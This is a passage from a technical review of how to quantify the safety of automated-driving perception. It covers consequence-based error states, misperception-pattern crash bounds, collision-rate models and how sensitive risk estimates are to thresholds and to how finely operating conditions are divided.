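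The paper claims a larger safety gain than competing monitors provide, but these results do not support that. Salvi and colleagues suggest that little improvement was possible because the domain already excluded the unreliable conditions. This is hard to accept, because the detector still missed objects in about 40% of the permitted frames. More likely, the measured conditions do not separate those frames from the rest. The rules are more convincing as a description of where the detector does badly than as a way to catch its errors.

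### Sensing the conditions

If the same camera has to detect pedestrians and recognise rain, a dirty lens or darkness could affect both tasks. Salvi and colleagues calculate brightness, contrast and blur from the same image the detector receives. The wrapper's developers reply that quality factors can come from other sources, such as a rain sensor, a clock, GPS or a weather service. These sources work for rain and darkness, but less well for a smear on the lens or glare from a wet road.

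Calibration can account for some of the sensor's mistakes. Suppose that 5% of encounters are in rain, that the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in rain and 0.1% otherwise, and that the rain sensor fails to detect rain one time in ten. If developers sort the calibration data by the sensor's readings instead of the true weather, the leaf for "no rain detected" has a miss rate of 0.15%, which includes the effect of undetected rain. The figure holds only while the sensor fails as often as it did during calibration.

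### Errors on a clear day

Many errors are unrelated to the listed conditions. A detector might miss a person carrying a large mirror or crouching beside a parked car, even on a dry afternoon on a road within the operational design domain. The domain's description covers roads, weather and traffic in general terms, so it cannot list every unusual thing a car might meet there.

The wrapper's developers have two answers. First, errors of this kind count towards the leaf's bound if they occur in the calibration data, so the estimate for dry daylight remains valid on average. Second, developers can add application-specific factors when the leaves are too coarse, as Jöckel and colleagues did for natural killer cells. Neither helps a car recognise the person with the mirror, and the wrapper assigns that person the same low bound as everyone else that afternoon.

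The scope model can recognise unfamiliar inputs if it compares the current data with the development data instead of only checking coordinates. Jöckel and colleagues suggest such a comparison for the intensities in a blood sample, but did not build one because all their samples were within the intended scope. The traffic-sign study omitted the scope model for the same reason, and the pedestrian study evaluated only the estimates based on input quality. The three studies therefore provide evidence for the failure bounds within known conditions, but not for the estimate of whether an input falls outside those conditions.

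## States defined by the consequence for the whole system

An accuracy score, a confidence score and a weather category describe the detector or its surroundings. None depends on what the car does after an error, yet the same error can be harmless or fatal. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs about 19 metres to stop. If its detector misses a pedestrian 80 metres away in one camera frame, the car can still stop in time if it detects the person within the next four seconds. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, the car will hit them even if it detects them immediately, and one missed frame at ten frames per second raises the impact speed from about 29 to 33 km/h.

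Engineers who define states by consequence do not rate an error until they know how the rest of the system would respond to it. Accuracy and safety can move in opposite directions. Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, model a robot arm that has to avoid a person's hand. They sped up a detector by having it process only the important part of each image. The detector became slightly less accurate, but the arm's calculated probability of collision in critical situations fell by 11% because the detector could process more images before contact. An engineer using accuracy bands would have recorded this change as a small degradation.

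### Benign, safety-relevant and severe errors

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Intel and Mobileye, grades errors by their effect on the planner, the software that decides when the car brakes. An error is safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, either by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. It is severe if it could also cause a collision in the top two of ISO 26262's four severity classes, which cover severe and fatal injuries. The paper's first estimate of that boundary is a speed difference of 30 km/h on impact.

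When one car follows another, an error that hides danger is safety-relevant if:

perceived distance > safe distance > real distance

The safe distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. A vehicle that the system fails to detect counts as infinitely far away. An analyst can turn these definitions into three mutually exclusive states by assigning each error to the highest grade it reaches. The examples below assume a car that needs a 50-metre gap.

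| State | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The planner's safety decision stays the same | The detector misses a vehicle 80 metres ahead |
| Safety-relevant | The decision changes, but any collision would be minor | It misses a slightly slower vehicle 40 metres ahead |
| Severe | The decision changes, and a collision could cause severe or fatal injuries | It misses a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead |

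*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale. It multiplies an object's criticality, which rises as the time to a possible collision falls, by the severity of that collision. For pedestrians, severity comes from a statistical model of real accidents. The model gives a 40-year-old pedestrian a 34% chance of serious injury at 30 km/h and 80% at 50 km/h. The chance of death is about 5% at 50 km/h and 84% at 80 km/h.

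The metric sensibly places these three collisions in different severity ranges. But it classes the lowest range as harmless to the pedestrian because the chance of serious injury is below 50%, and a one-in-three chance is hardly harmless. Analysts would do better to keep the probabilities, as Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) do when they express the severity of simulated collisions as a probability of injury or property damage.

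Like accuracy bands, these grades depend on ground truth, so a car cannot assign them while it is driving.

### Hazardous misperception patterns

A single missed frame rarely causes a crash, so engineers also need a way to describe dangerous sequences of errors. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues provide one in *The missing link*. Their Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template for an argument that connects a detector's test results with the car's crash rate. It relies on three definitions:

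- A misperception is a frame in which the component's output differs from the truth.
- A frame misperception pattern selects misperceptions of one kind, such as every frame in which the detector misses a vehicle within 20 metres.
- A hazardous misperception pattern pairs a sensitive scenario, in which a wrong action by the car would cause a crash, with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause that action.

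For example, a car may be waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The wrong action is to turn when an oncoming car is too close, and the dangerous sequence is a run of frames in which the detector misses or misplaces that car. Missing a car parked behind the turning car would not be part of this pattern.

For each hazardous pattern, the probability of a crash is a product of three factors:

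P(crash, S, M) = P(S) · P(M | S) · P(crash | S, M)

Here S is the sensitive scenario and M is the sequence of misperceptions. The first factor is how often the scenario arises, the second is how often the detector produces the sequence within it, and the third is how often the two together end in a crash. Engineers find an upper bound for each factor and multiply the bounds. They must also show that misperceptions cannot cause a crash in that scenario unless the sequence occurs. Otherwise, the product would leave out some crashes.

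The total is the sum over all patterns, plus an allowance for crashes that no pattern covers. If two scenarios overlap, engineers give the overlap its own pattern to avoid counting it twice. The allowance is harder to justify. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American catalogue of scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% uncovered. They acknowledge that this applies data about human drivers to automated cars, and a detector may make mistakes that people rarely make.

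The second factor is difficult to measure directly because a good detector seldom produces a dangerous sequence. ISCaP therefore divides it by perception-only conditions, which affect how well the detector works but do not constrain how the car drives:

P(M | S) = Σ_c P(c | S) · P(M | S, c)

This is the same sum over operating conditions, restricted to one scenario. The shares P(c | S) may differ from those for driving in general. For example, rain is more common in scenarios that involve a slippery road.

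### Fourteen missed frames

Salay and colleagues analyze one pattern, in which a car approaching a stopped car interrupts its braking because its detector misses the stopped car. The approaching car in their example drives at up to 40 km/h in a small city, in clear summer daylight. Its detector, PointPillars, processes ten lidar frames per second.

From 40 km/h, the car starts braking gently about 35 metres from the obstacle. An interruption to this braking is most dangerous if it begins at 19.65 metres, when the car has slowed to about 29 km/h. If the car then accelerates for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, it has about 15.5 metres left, almost exactly the distance it needs to stop with its hardest braking. The car's tracker keeps each detected object between frames and drops it only after nine consecutive misses, so a dangerous interruption requires at least 14 missed frames: nine before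 the tracker drops the obstacle and five while the car accelerates.

In tests on the KITTI driving dataset, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Salay and colleagues add a margin for sampling error, then assume that misses are independent and calculate the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, the longest that gentle braking can take.

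| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Upper bound on miss rate per frame | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The total is 0.0000998, or about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume that the car approaches a stopped car every 500 metres. Since it travels 1.11 metres per frame, about 0.22% of frames complete such an approach. They also assume that every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash, although some would not. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.00000022 crashes per frame, or one crash in about 126 hours of driving at 36,000 frames an hour.

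This is an upper bound based on cautious assumptions, and much of it reflects a shortage of data. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the total, even though their measured miss rate was lower, because the margin is wide with only 67 frames. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured rate, the total would fall to about a ninth. This supports collecting more crowded scenes before trying to improve the detector's performance in them.

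The independence assumption could make the bound too low. Salay and colleagues concede that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in a thousand went unrecognised every time, those cars alone would produce ten times as many dangerous sequences as the calculated bound allows.

### From errors per hour to collisions per hour

Oboril and colleagues use a simpler calculation that does not require a separate analysis of each error sequence. A collision needs both a perception error and a potentially dangerous traffic situation, one in which that error would cause a collision. Missing a vehicle ahead is harmless if that vehicle is pulling away, for example. They multiply the two rates within each speed range and add the results:

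collision rate = Σᵢ pᵢ · eᵢ · sᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of driving time in speed range i, eᵢ is the hourly error rate in that range, and sᵢ is the probability of being in a dangerous situation. The full model also sums over road types and separates errors that exaggerate danger from those that hide it.

They estimated the situations from drone recordings of German highways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or the following car was less than five seconds from a possible collision with it.

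| Speed | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| All | 100% | | 19.9% |

Oboril and colleagues conclude that only 19.9% of severe perception errors can become collisions. For a target of one million hours between severe collisions, they say the error rate should be below 0.00001 per hour. That rate would allow a collision every 500,000 hours, so the correct limit is the stricter 0.000005 in their detailed results. Human drivers on German highways have a severe accident about once every 130,000 hours.

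They also ran the model in reverse to estimate the collision rate from measured errors. In 1.4 hours of recordings, PointPillars made three severe misses, totaling 17 frames. From these misses, the model estimates a severe collision about every 25 minutes. The estimate assumes that every missed vehicle was stationary and that the car was driving at the speed limit, and it counts each missed frame as a separate error. The detector was also an academic one that used only lidar, so the result demonstrates the method rather than the safety of a real car.

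#### Are errors and dangerous situations independent?

The 19.9% figure is the share of driving time spent in dangerous situations. It equals the share of errors that occur in those situations only if errors are equally common in all situations. If errors were three times as frequent in dangerous situations as elsewhere, about 43% of errors would occur there, and the same average error rate would produce more than twice as many collisions.

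Errors could be either more or less likely in dangerous situations. Heavy spray from a braking lorry could hide the lorry when detecting it matters most. But a dangerously close vehicle is usually easier to detect than one far away. Developers can avoid assuming independence by measuring the error rate within dangerous situations, as ISCaP requires for each scenario.

The eight-state driving model builds on *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In it, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that hazardous surroundings may be especially difficult for perception. Like the later one, their model has states for overlooked and late-detected hazards and assigns each state a probability of ending in an accident.

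In these results, a nominal state can contribute more to the risk of an accident than a degraded one. If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours is almost 2%. If one in a million correctly perceived hazards also ends in an accident, because the car's safety monitor responds badly, the chance rises to about 80%. The car meets a hazard roughly every 20 seconds, so even a very small risk per hazard adds up. However, the accident probabilities per hazard are assumptions. The model also assumes that the chance of an accident after an overlooked hazard is the same however long the car overlooks it, so the finding that duration hardly matters follows from that assumption.

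### Working backwards from an acceptable collision

A developer often needs the opposite calculation, from an acceptable level of harm to a requirement for the detector. In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive such requirements for highway driving. They treat errors in an object's position or speed separately from missed objects.

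Yu and colleagues test position errors by simulating a car at 130 km/h behind another at 80 km/h. Under RSS, the rear car needs a gap of 109.4 metres. The front car brakes hard, and the rear car reacts as if it had that gap, although the real gap is shorter by the position error. They increase the error until the cars collide with a speed difference of 50 km/h, the most they accept. The largest permitted error is 17 metres, which corresponds to a speed error of about 10 km/h.

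The 17 metres can be checked by hand. Both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the front car has stopped by the time of the collision. A rear car with 17 metres too little room to stop hits the front car at √(2 × 6 × 17), or about 14 metres per second (51 km/h). If Yu and colleagues had used the 30 km/h boundary from the Intel and Mobileye model, the permitted error would have been about 6 metres.

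For missed objects, they start from a limit of 0.68 accidents per million hours and divide the road ahead into 25-metre bands. For each band, they estimate how often a one-second miss would lead to a collision. They then choose the permitted miss rates that keep the total risk within the limit while requiring the least testing.

| Distance to the object | Permitted misses per million hours |
|---|---|
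| 0–25 metres | 5.08 |
| 25–50 metres | 5.87 |
| 50–75 metres | 26.3 |
| 75–100 metres | 82.3 |
| 100–125 metres | 207 |
| 125–150 metres | 465 |
| 150–175 metres | 748 |
| 175–200 metres | 1,560 |

The limits therefore allow misses at 80 metres to be 16 times as frequent as misses at 15 metres. They are for vehicles ahead on a highway and do not apply to pedestrians, but they quantify a difference that a single recall score does not show.

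The attempt to verify a requirement is less convincing. Yu and colleagues divide the limit for the 25–50 metre band into requirements for a camera detector and a lidar detector, then test whether the combined system meets it. They report a miss rate of 0.000138 and say that this satisfies the limit of 0.00000587. But 0.000138 is higher than the limit, and it is a share of frames, while the limit is a rate per hour. At ten frames per second, 0.000138 would mean about five missed frames an hour.

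### What changes with the planner

The main objection to these states is that they depend on the rest of the car as well as the detector. A software update that makes the car drive faster or follow more closely can turn a harmless miss into a severe one, even with the same detector. Similarly, the car in the ISCaP example can brake at no more than 2.86 metres per second squared. If it could brake at 8, the shortest dangerous interruption would last about 0.93 seconds instead of 0.48. The pattern would then require 19 missed frames instead of 14, and the bound on its probability would fall about 700-fold under the same independence assumption.

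Yu and colleagues found that the choice of driving model can also affect whether a car crashes. They simulated three models in 334 cases in which another vehicle cut in on a Chinese highway. The car crashed in three cases under one model and in none under RSS or the third model. They say a more robust planner allows looser requirements for perception, and advise developers to derive the requirements from their own planner instead of the simplified model in the paper.

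Salay and colleagues reply that most of the argument still holds when developers replace or retrain the detector, which they may do often. The scenarios, dangerous sequences and test datasets depend on the object-detection task, so developers can reuse them. They only need to measure the new detector's miss rate in each condition and recalculate the bounds. For example, a developer who replaced PointPillars would still use the 14-frame threshold.

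This answers the objection for a new detector but only partly for a new planner. The list of scenarios may still be valid, but engineers have to repeat the simulations that determine which sequences are dangerous, and they may have to update the scenario rates. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that avoids busy roads because its detector performs poorly there, so changing the detector could change where the car drives. Engineers therefore need to report the detector and planner versions, and the assumed speeds and braking limits, with any failure probability based on consequences.

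## How much the risk estimate depends on where thresholds are drawn

All four ways of defining states use thresholds, most of which another engineer could have set differently. Moving a threshold slightly can change the calculated risk severalfold or not at all. The effect depends mainly on how analysts assign a probability of harm to each state.

### One cut and three estimates

Suppose, with fictitious numbers, that analysts divide a car's driving into one-kilometre segments and measure the pedestrian detector's recall, q, in each. Recall varies between segments according to:

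P(q < t) = t²⁰

The average recall is 20/21, or about 0.95. The detector is nominal in a segment if q is at least 0.95, failed if q is below a cut c, and degraded otherwise. Analysts give each state a fixed probability of harm per segment: 0.000001 for nominal, 0.0001 for degraded and 0.01 for failed.

| Cut c | Degraded segments | Failed segments | Total risk per segment | Share of risk from failed segments |
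|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 35.5% | 0.32% | 0.000068 | 47% |
| 0.80 | 34.7% | 1.15% | 0.00015 | 77% |
| 0.85 | 32.0% | 3.88% | 0.00042 | 92% |

Moving the cut c from 0.80 to 0.85 raises the estimate sixfold, although the detector and the roads are the same. The move reclassifies only 2.7% of segments, but it multiplies the assumed harm in each of them by 100. The boundary between nominal and degraded matters much less. With c at 0.80, the estimate stays between 0.00013 and 0.00017 wherever that boundary is set from 0.90 to 0.97.

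Hardware analyses can be just as sensitive to the definition of failure. *Reference-state System Reliability method for scalable uncertainty quantification of coherent systems* (2026) divides a network's condition into three states. The probability that the network loses its overall connection is 0.00247. If failure also includes having no independent backup routes, the probability is 0.104, about 42 times as high. But those two definitions describe physically different network conditions, whereas a detector with a recall of 0.79 is almost the same as one with a recall of 0.81.

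### When the cut makes no difference

Using one fixed harm probability above the recall threshold c and another below it implies that harm becomes a hundred times more likely when recall falls below c. An analyst who moves c without revising these probabilities therefore changes the claim about how likely some segments are to cause harm. For example, a segment with a recall of 0.82 has a harm probability of 0.0001 if c is 0.80 and 0.01 if c is 0.85, and at most one of these can be right.

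Suppose instead that harm is a function of recall, h(q), and that each band receives the average harm of the segments in it. The total is then:

E[h(q)] = Σ_b P(b) · E[h(q) | b]

This holds for any division into bands. For example, if h(q) = 0.001 × (1 − q), the total is 0.001/21, or about 0.000048, wherever the thresholds are drawn.

| Cut c | Average harm, degraded | Average harm, failed | Total risk per segment |
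|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.000094 | 0.00029 | 0.000048 |
| 0.80 | 0.000090 | 0.00024 | 0.000048 |
| 0.85 | 0.000084 | 0.00019 | 0.000048 |

Raising the cutoff below which a segment counts as failed moves the worst degraded segments into the failed band. These are milder than the segments already there, so the failed band becomes more common but its average harm falls. The degraded band's average harm also falls because it has lost its worst segments. These changes cancel out exactly, so the total risk estimate stays the same.

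The sixfold range therefore comes from keeping the old harm figures after redrawing the bands. Cautious analysts may give every segment the harm of the worst segment in its band. With the same harm function, this gives totals of 0.00011 to 0.00012 for the three cuts, which are about two and a half times too high but nearly constant. If analysts calculate the worst cases with c at 0.80 and keep them when they move the cut, the range widens to 0.00011–0.00013. Keeping old harm figures becomes a serious problem when the figures for neighbouring bands are far apart, as in the first table.

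Even with correct average miss rates for each band, the share of total risk attributed to the failed state depends on the threshold, rising from 2% with c at 0.75 to 16% with c at 0.85. Multiplying these averages at an AND gate can also underestimate the risk. Suppose two detectors have the same recall as each other in every segment but otherwise miss people independently. The true probability that both miss a pedestrian is 0.0043, but multiplying their average miss rates within each band gives 0.0037 to 0.0039, depending on c, because both detectors are at their worst in the same segments of each band.

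### Segments close to the cut

Analysts can measure only the share of a segment's pedestrians that the detector found, which may differ from the segment's true recall. If each segment contains 20 pedestrians and misses are independent, 2.4% of segments have a measured recall below 0.80, about twice the true share of 1.15%. With 100 pedestrians per segment, the figure is 1.5%. The measured share is too high because more segments lie just above the cut than just below it, so chance moves more segments into the failed band than out of it. With the fixed harm figures and 20 pedestrians per segment, the estimated risk is 0.00026 instead of 0.00015.

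Measuring the average harm in each band would correct this, but harm is rare and few segments fall in the failed band. Of 10,000 recorded segments, about 32 would have a true recall below 0.75, compared with 388 below 0.85. A low threshold isolates the most dangerous driving but leaves little data for estimating its average harm.

#### The length of the averaging window

The choice of one-kilometre segments is also arbitrary. Suppose analysts combine neighbouring segments into pairs with equal numbers of pedestrians, and recall varies independently between neighbours. Only about 0.1% of the two-kilometre segments then have a recall below 0.80, because a bad kilometre is usually next to a better one. With the same harm figures per kilometre, the estimate falls from 0.00015 to 0.000049. If neighbouring segments always had the same recall, combining them would not change the estimate. Real roads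 are somewhere in between, so the effect of segment length depends on how long bad conditions last.

Requirements can also set the window over which misses are counted. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. One requirement allows the detector to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Another requires that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian in at most one frame. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would meet that limit in only 96% of sequences. It would need a miss rate of about 3.3% to meet the second requirement. An engineer could therefore call the same detector acceptable or failed, depending on the window.

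Results from other fields on the effect of window length are mixed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) averages warning scores over a sliding window. Predictions based on only the latest observation were inaccurate, while longer windows improved accuracy but mostly delayed detection. The best length varied considerably between methods and types of threshold. In *Measures of Reliability Risk for the Australian Energy Sector* (2026), windows that covered half of the simulated period or less gave unreliable estimates. By contrast, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found its risk monitor fairly robust to window length, although short windows worked better for abrupt changes and long ones for gradual changes. A pedestrian detector could reasonably be tested with several lengths, since it can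 face both gradual changes, such as fog building up, and abrupt ones, such as the car entering a tunnel.

#### Flickering between states

A detector whose confidence is close to a threshold may also change state repeatedly. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, describe a detector applied to a car ahead on a highway. At close range, its confidence stays at 0.90 or above. Beyond 70 metres, it fluctuates and briefly falls as low as 0.24, even though the car remains visible. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector would appear to stop detecting the car and then detect it again.

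One remedy is hysteresis, which makes a state harder to leave than a single threshold does. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) turns a warning on only after several consecutive frames with a detected collision object, and off only after several without one. This helped considerably on real camera data with annotated objects, but only a little on data without annotations. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, keeps a confidently detected object for up to two frames after the detector loses it.

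These rules add thresholds of their own and can delay a response. At ten frames per second, waiting for three more frames takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres.

### Thresholds inside the metric

A detector produces boxes with confidence scores, so analysts need two more thresholds to decide which boxes count as pedestrians found. The discussion so far has left these thresholds out by treating recall as a simple count.

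#### How much overlap makes a detection?

The first threshold is the required overlap between the detector's box and the one that annotators drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes have the same size and one is shifted sideways by a distance s, then:

IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)

Here w is the width of the boxes. For a person 60 centimetres wide, an IoU threshold of 0.5 allows a shift of up to 20 centimetres, and a threshold of 0.7 allows up to about 11. A box that is 15 centimetres off is therefore correct at 0.5 and wrong at 0.7, though the car should brake either way.

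*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that most applications use an overlap threshold of 0.5, but it uses 0.7 for an aircraft landing system because the task is safety-critical. Borg and colleagues chose 0.5 after a team discussion. They show two boxes with overlaps of 0.3 and 0.4, which count as false positives at that threshold, and point out that braking would still be right if the people in those boxes were in the car's path.

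The overlap threshold can change which model scores best. Jiang and colleagues tested models that outline a car pixel by pixel in clear daylight. They scored each model by average precision, once at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and once averaged over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Model | Threshold of 0.5 | Average over 0.50–0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| RTMDet | 0.593 | 0.349 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.579 | 0.376 |
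| ConvNeXt-V2 | 0.553 | 0.395 |

These three models rank in the opposite order on the second measure. If an engineer required a score of 0.5 for the nominal state, all three would pass on the first measure and none on the second. A fourth model, Mask2Former, scored highest on both.

Studies also differ in how they count poorly fitting bounding boxes. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, count a pedestrian as missed if no box overlaps the pedestrian enough. Borg and colleagues count a miss only if there is no box at all. Suppose a detector draws good boxes around 90 of 100 pedestrians, poor boxes around six and none around the other four. The first rule gives ten misses, which is over a 7% limit, and the second gives four, which is under it.

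The overlap itself can serve as the score, which avoids the hit-or-miss decision. Gamerdinger and colleagues consider this more informative, but note that it still leaves out speed and object type.

#### How confident must the detector be?

The second threshold is the confidence score below which analysts discard a box. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured its effect on the detection of almost 195,000 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities, with the overlap threshold fixed at 0.5. The table shows the miss rates of four of the eight detectors they tested.

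| Detector | No score cut | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

Applying a threshold of 0.75, compared with none, multiplies the four detectors' miss rates by three to nine and moves MGAN from worst to second best. The threshold also affects some pedestrians more than others. For Cascade R-CNN, a hidden right knee raises the miss rate by 1.6 percentage points without a threshold and by 12.6 points with a threshold of 0.75.

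The lowest miss rates may not be achievable in a car, because removing the score threshold also lets in boxes that are little more than guesses. Borg and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.448 to keep false positives within 0.1% per image. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses 0.75, partly because values from 0.70 to 0.80 are common. That is a weak reason, since a score of 0.75 can mean different things for different detectors.

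*TRUE-Colon* (2026) compares detectors of polyps in the bowel. A shared score threshold of 0.2 penalised one detector, RT-DETR, because it produced too many detections at low scores. The comparison was fairer when each detector had its own threshold, chosen to give similar false positive rates of about 4–5%, and RT-DETR then had the best balance of precision and recall.

#### Reusing a cut in the rain

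A threshold that meets a requirement in one condition may not meet it in another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this for lidar detection of cars. They rejected detections whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold and set a limit on the average share of wrong detections among those accepted in each frame. When they treated frames as independent, some thresholds met the limit at short distance or in clear weather but not at long distance or in rain.

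A threshold that rejects almost every detection will also meet this limit, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors. Patel and Jung found that the thresholds that still met the limit in a new condition rejected most of the correct detections, so they also report the share of correct detections accepted for each threshold that meets the limit. In rain, a standard measure of how well uncertainty separates right detections from wrong ones did not get worse, so engineers could not have used it to tell that the threshold had stopped working.

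When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, neither of their datasets was large enough to show that any target limit was met. Demonstrating a limit of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent recordings in each condition, even if there are no errors.

### Four remedies and their costs

#### Derive the cut from the consequences

If harm is 0.001 × (1 − q) and a developer will accept at most 0.0002 in any segment, the cut c has to be 0.80. The developer has to know the harm function and choose the limit instead of choosing c directly. Yu and colleagues set their highway requirements this way. Pai takes the failure budget for his sign detector from an earlier safety assessment, partly to make his results comparable with it.

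*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes setting the score threshold no higher than the value that gives the lowest miss rate on validation data for pedestrians in the foreground, whom it treats as safety-critical. This prioritizes avoiding the most dangerous misses, but finding no misses among 1,000 independent pedestrians is still compatible with a miss rate of 0.3%. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms, which the developer has to limit separately.

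#### Report results for several cuts

Analysts can recompute the risk at several thresholds using the same data. For example, *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* (2026) compares models at four score thresholds and finds the same ranking at each, but warns that a stable ranking does not make every detection right. In the recall example, reporting a risk of "0.000068 to 0.00042" is more honest than reporting 0.00015 alone, but it does not help a developer whose limit is 0.0002, because the range falls on both sides of that limit. Analysts should also choose the range of thresholds before seeing the results, since *TRUE-Colon* warns that fitting thresholds to the test data overstates performance.

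Jiang and colleagues define a detector's reliable range as the greatest distance at which its detection quality exceeds one threshold with a probability above a second threshold, then average this range over many values of both thresholds. For detecting a car on a rainy night, a model called GLIP had an average range of 37 metres, compared with 22 metres for DyHead, even though DyHead had the higher average precision.

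Averaging results across thresholds can hide how much they depend on the threshold chosen. One detector's reliable range changed smoothly with the thresholds in daylight but abruptly on rainy nights. Jiang and colleagues recommend low thresholds for emergency braking and high ones for precise lane keeping, so a developer of an emergency brake would learn more from the results at low thresholds than from the average.

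#### Make the boundary gradual

With a fuzzy boundary, a segment can be partly degraded and partly failed. If membership of the failed state falls linearly from 1 at a recall of 0.75 to 0 at 0.85, the total risk under the original harm figures is 0.00018, which is the average of the results for every sharp cut between those two recall values.

Replacing sharp cuts with a slope removes the sudden change when a segment moves from 0.79 to 0.81, but somebody still has to decide where the slope begins and ends. Moving the whole slope down by 0.05 gives a risk estimate of 0.000077, and moving it up by 0.05 gives 0.00051. This nearly sevenfold range is slightly wider than the range with sharp cuts. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) starts from ordinary fault trees, in which each component is either operational or failed, so an analyst still has to define failure before using one.

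#### Replace the states with a continuous function

The last option is to estimate h(q) and the distribution of q, then calculate the average harm. If a fault tree needs states, analysts can divide the function into narrow bands and calculate bounds on the error. *Monomial ideals and the Scarf complex for coherent systems in reliability theory* describes a general way to map continuous component states to discrete ones and apply the resulting bounds to the continuous system. In the recall example, using the best and worst harm in each band gives lower and upper bounds on the total. With bands 0.05 wide, the bounds are 0.00005 apart, which is about as large as the risk. With bands 0.01 wide, they are 0.00001 apart.

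Harm is hard to estimate at low recall, where there are few segments to learn from. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* models performance with continuous distributions but gives failures special attention, because they usually have the most severe consequences and reliable components seldom provide enough examples of them. As a precaution, it also treats some very large errors as failures, so it still needs a threshold at the dangerous end of the scale.

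## Coarse or fine divisions of operating conditions

An engineer can divide the pedestrian detector's operating conditions into three cells or into thousands. With too few cells, each one mixes situations of very different risk, which can make a fault tree's result badly wrong. With too many, most cells contain so little test data that their failure rates are almost unknown.

### Two sensors in three conditions

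The danger of coarse cells is greatest at an AND gate. Suppose the car in the pedestrian example has two sensors with the same miss rates: 0.001 in dry daylight, 0.01 on dry nights and 0.1 on wet nights. These conditions make up 80%, 15% and 5% of encounters, and the sensors miss people independently within each condition. The probability that both miss the same pedestrian is:

0.80 × 0.001² + 0.15 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.1² ≈ 0.00052

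An analyst who has only the average miss rate of 0.0073 would square it and get 0.000053, which is about ten times too low. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) identifies the missing term as the covariance of the two networks' errors, which is zero only if their failures are independent. Here the covariance is about 0.00046, or 90% of the total.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two sensing channels can make redundancy look more effective than it is. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that if two independent channels each fail with probability p, both fail with probability p². It gives a human-level crash probability of about 0.00002, and squaring that gives four in ten billion. If operating conditions affected both channels as strongly as in the pedestrian example, the true figure would be about ten times higher.

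Some divisions correct the error much better than others with the same number of cells.

| Division | Calculated probability of a joint miss | Share of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 0.000053 | 10% |
| Daylight; all nights | 0.00021 | 41% |
| All dry conditions; wet nights | 0.00051 | 98% |
| All three conditions | 0.00052 | 100% |

Two cells are enough if one of them isolates wet nights, but if wet nights are themselves a mixture of conditions, even three are too few. For example, if each sensor's wet-night miss rate of 0.1 combines a rate of 0.05 on lit streets with one of 0.3 on unlit streets, the probability of a joint miss doubles to about 0.0010.

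*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) uses a similar two-part division for freight trains. The two detection channels have separate cameras, processor boards and power supplies, but fog, sandstorms and snow can corrupt the images from both. The assessment treats such weather as a detectable common cause of failure and argues that the channels are independent only for conditions without it. Even in those conditions, multiplying the channels' miss rates is valid only if nothing else, such as darkness, makes both worse at the same time.

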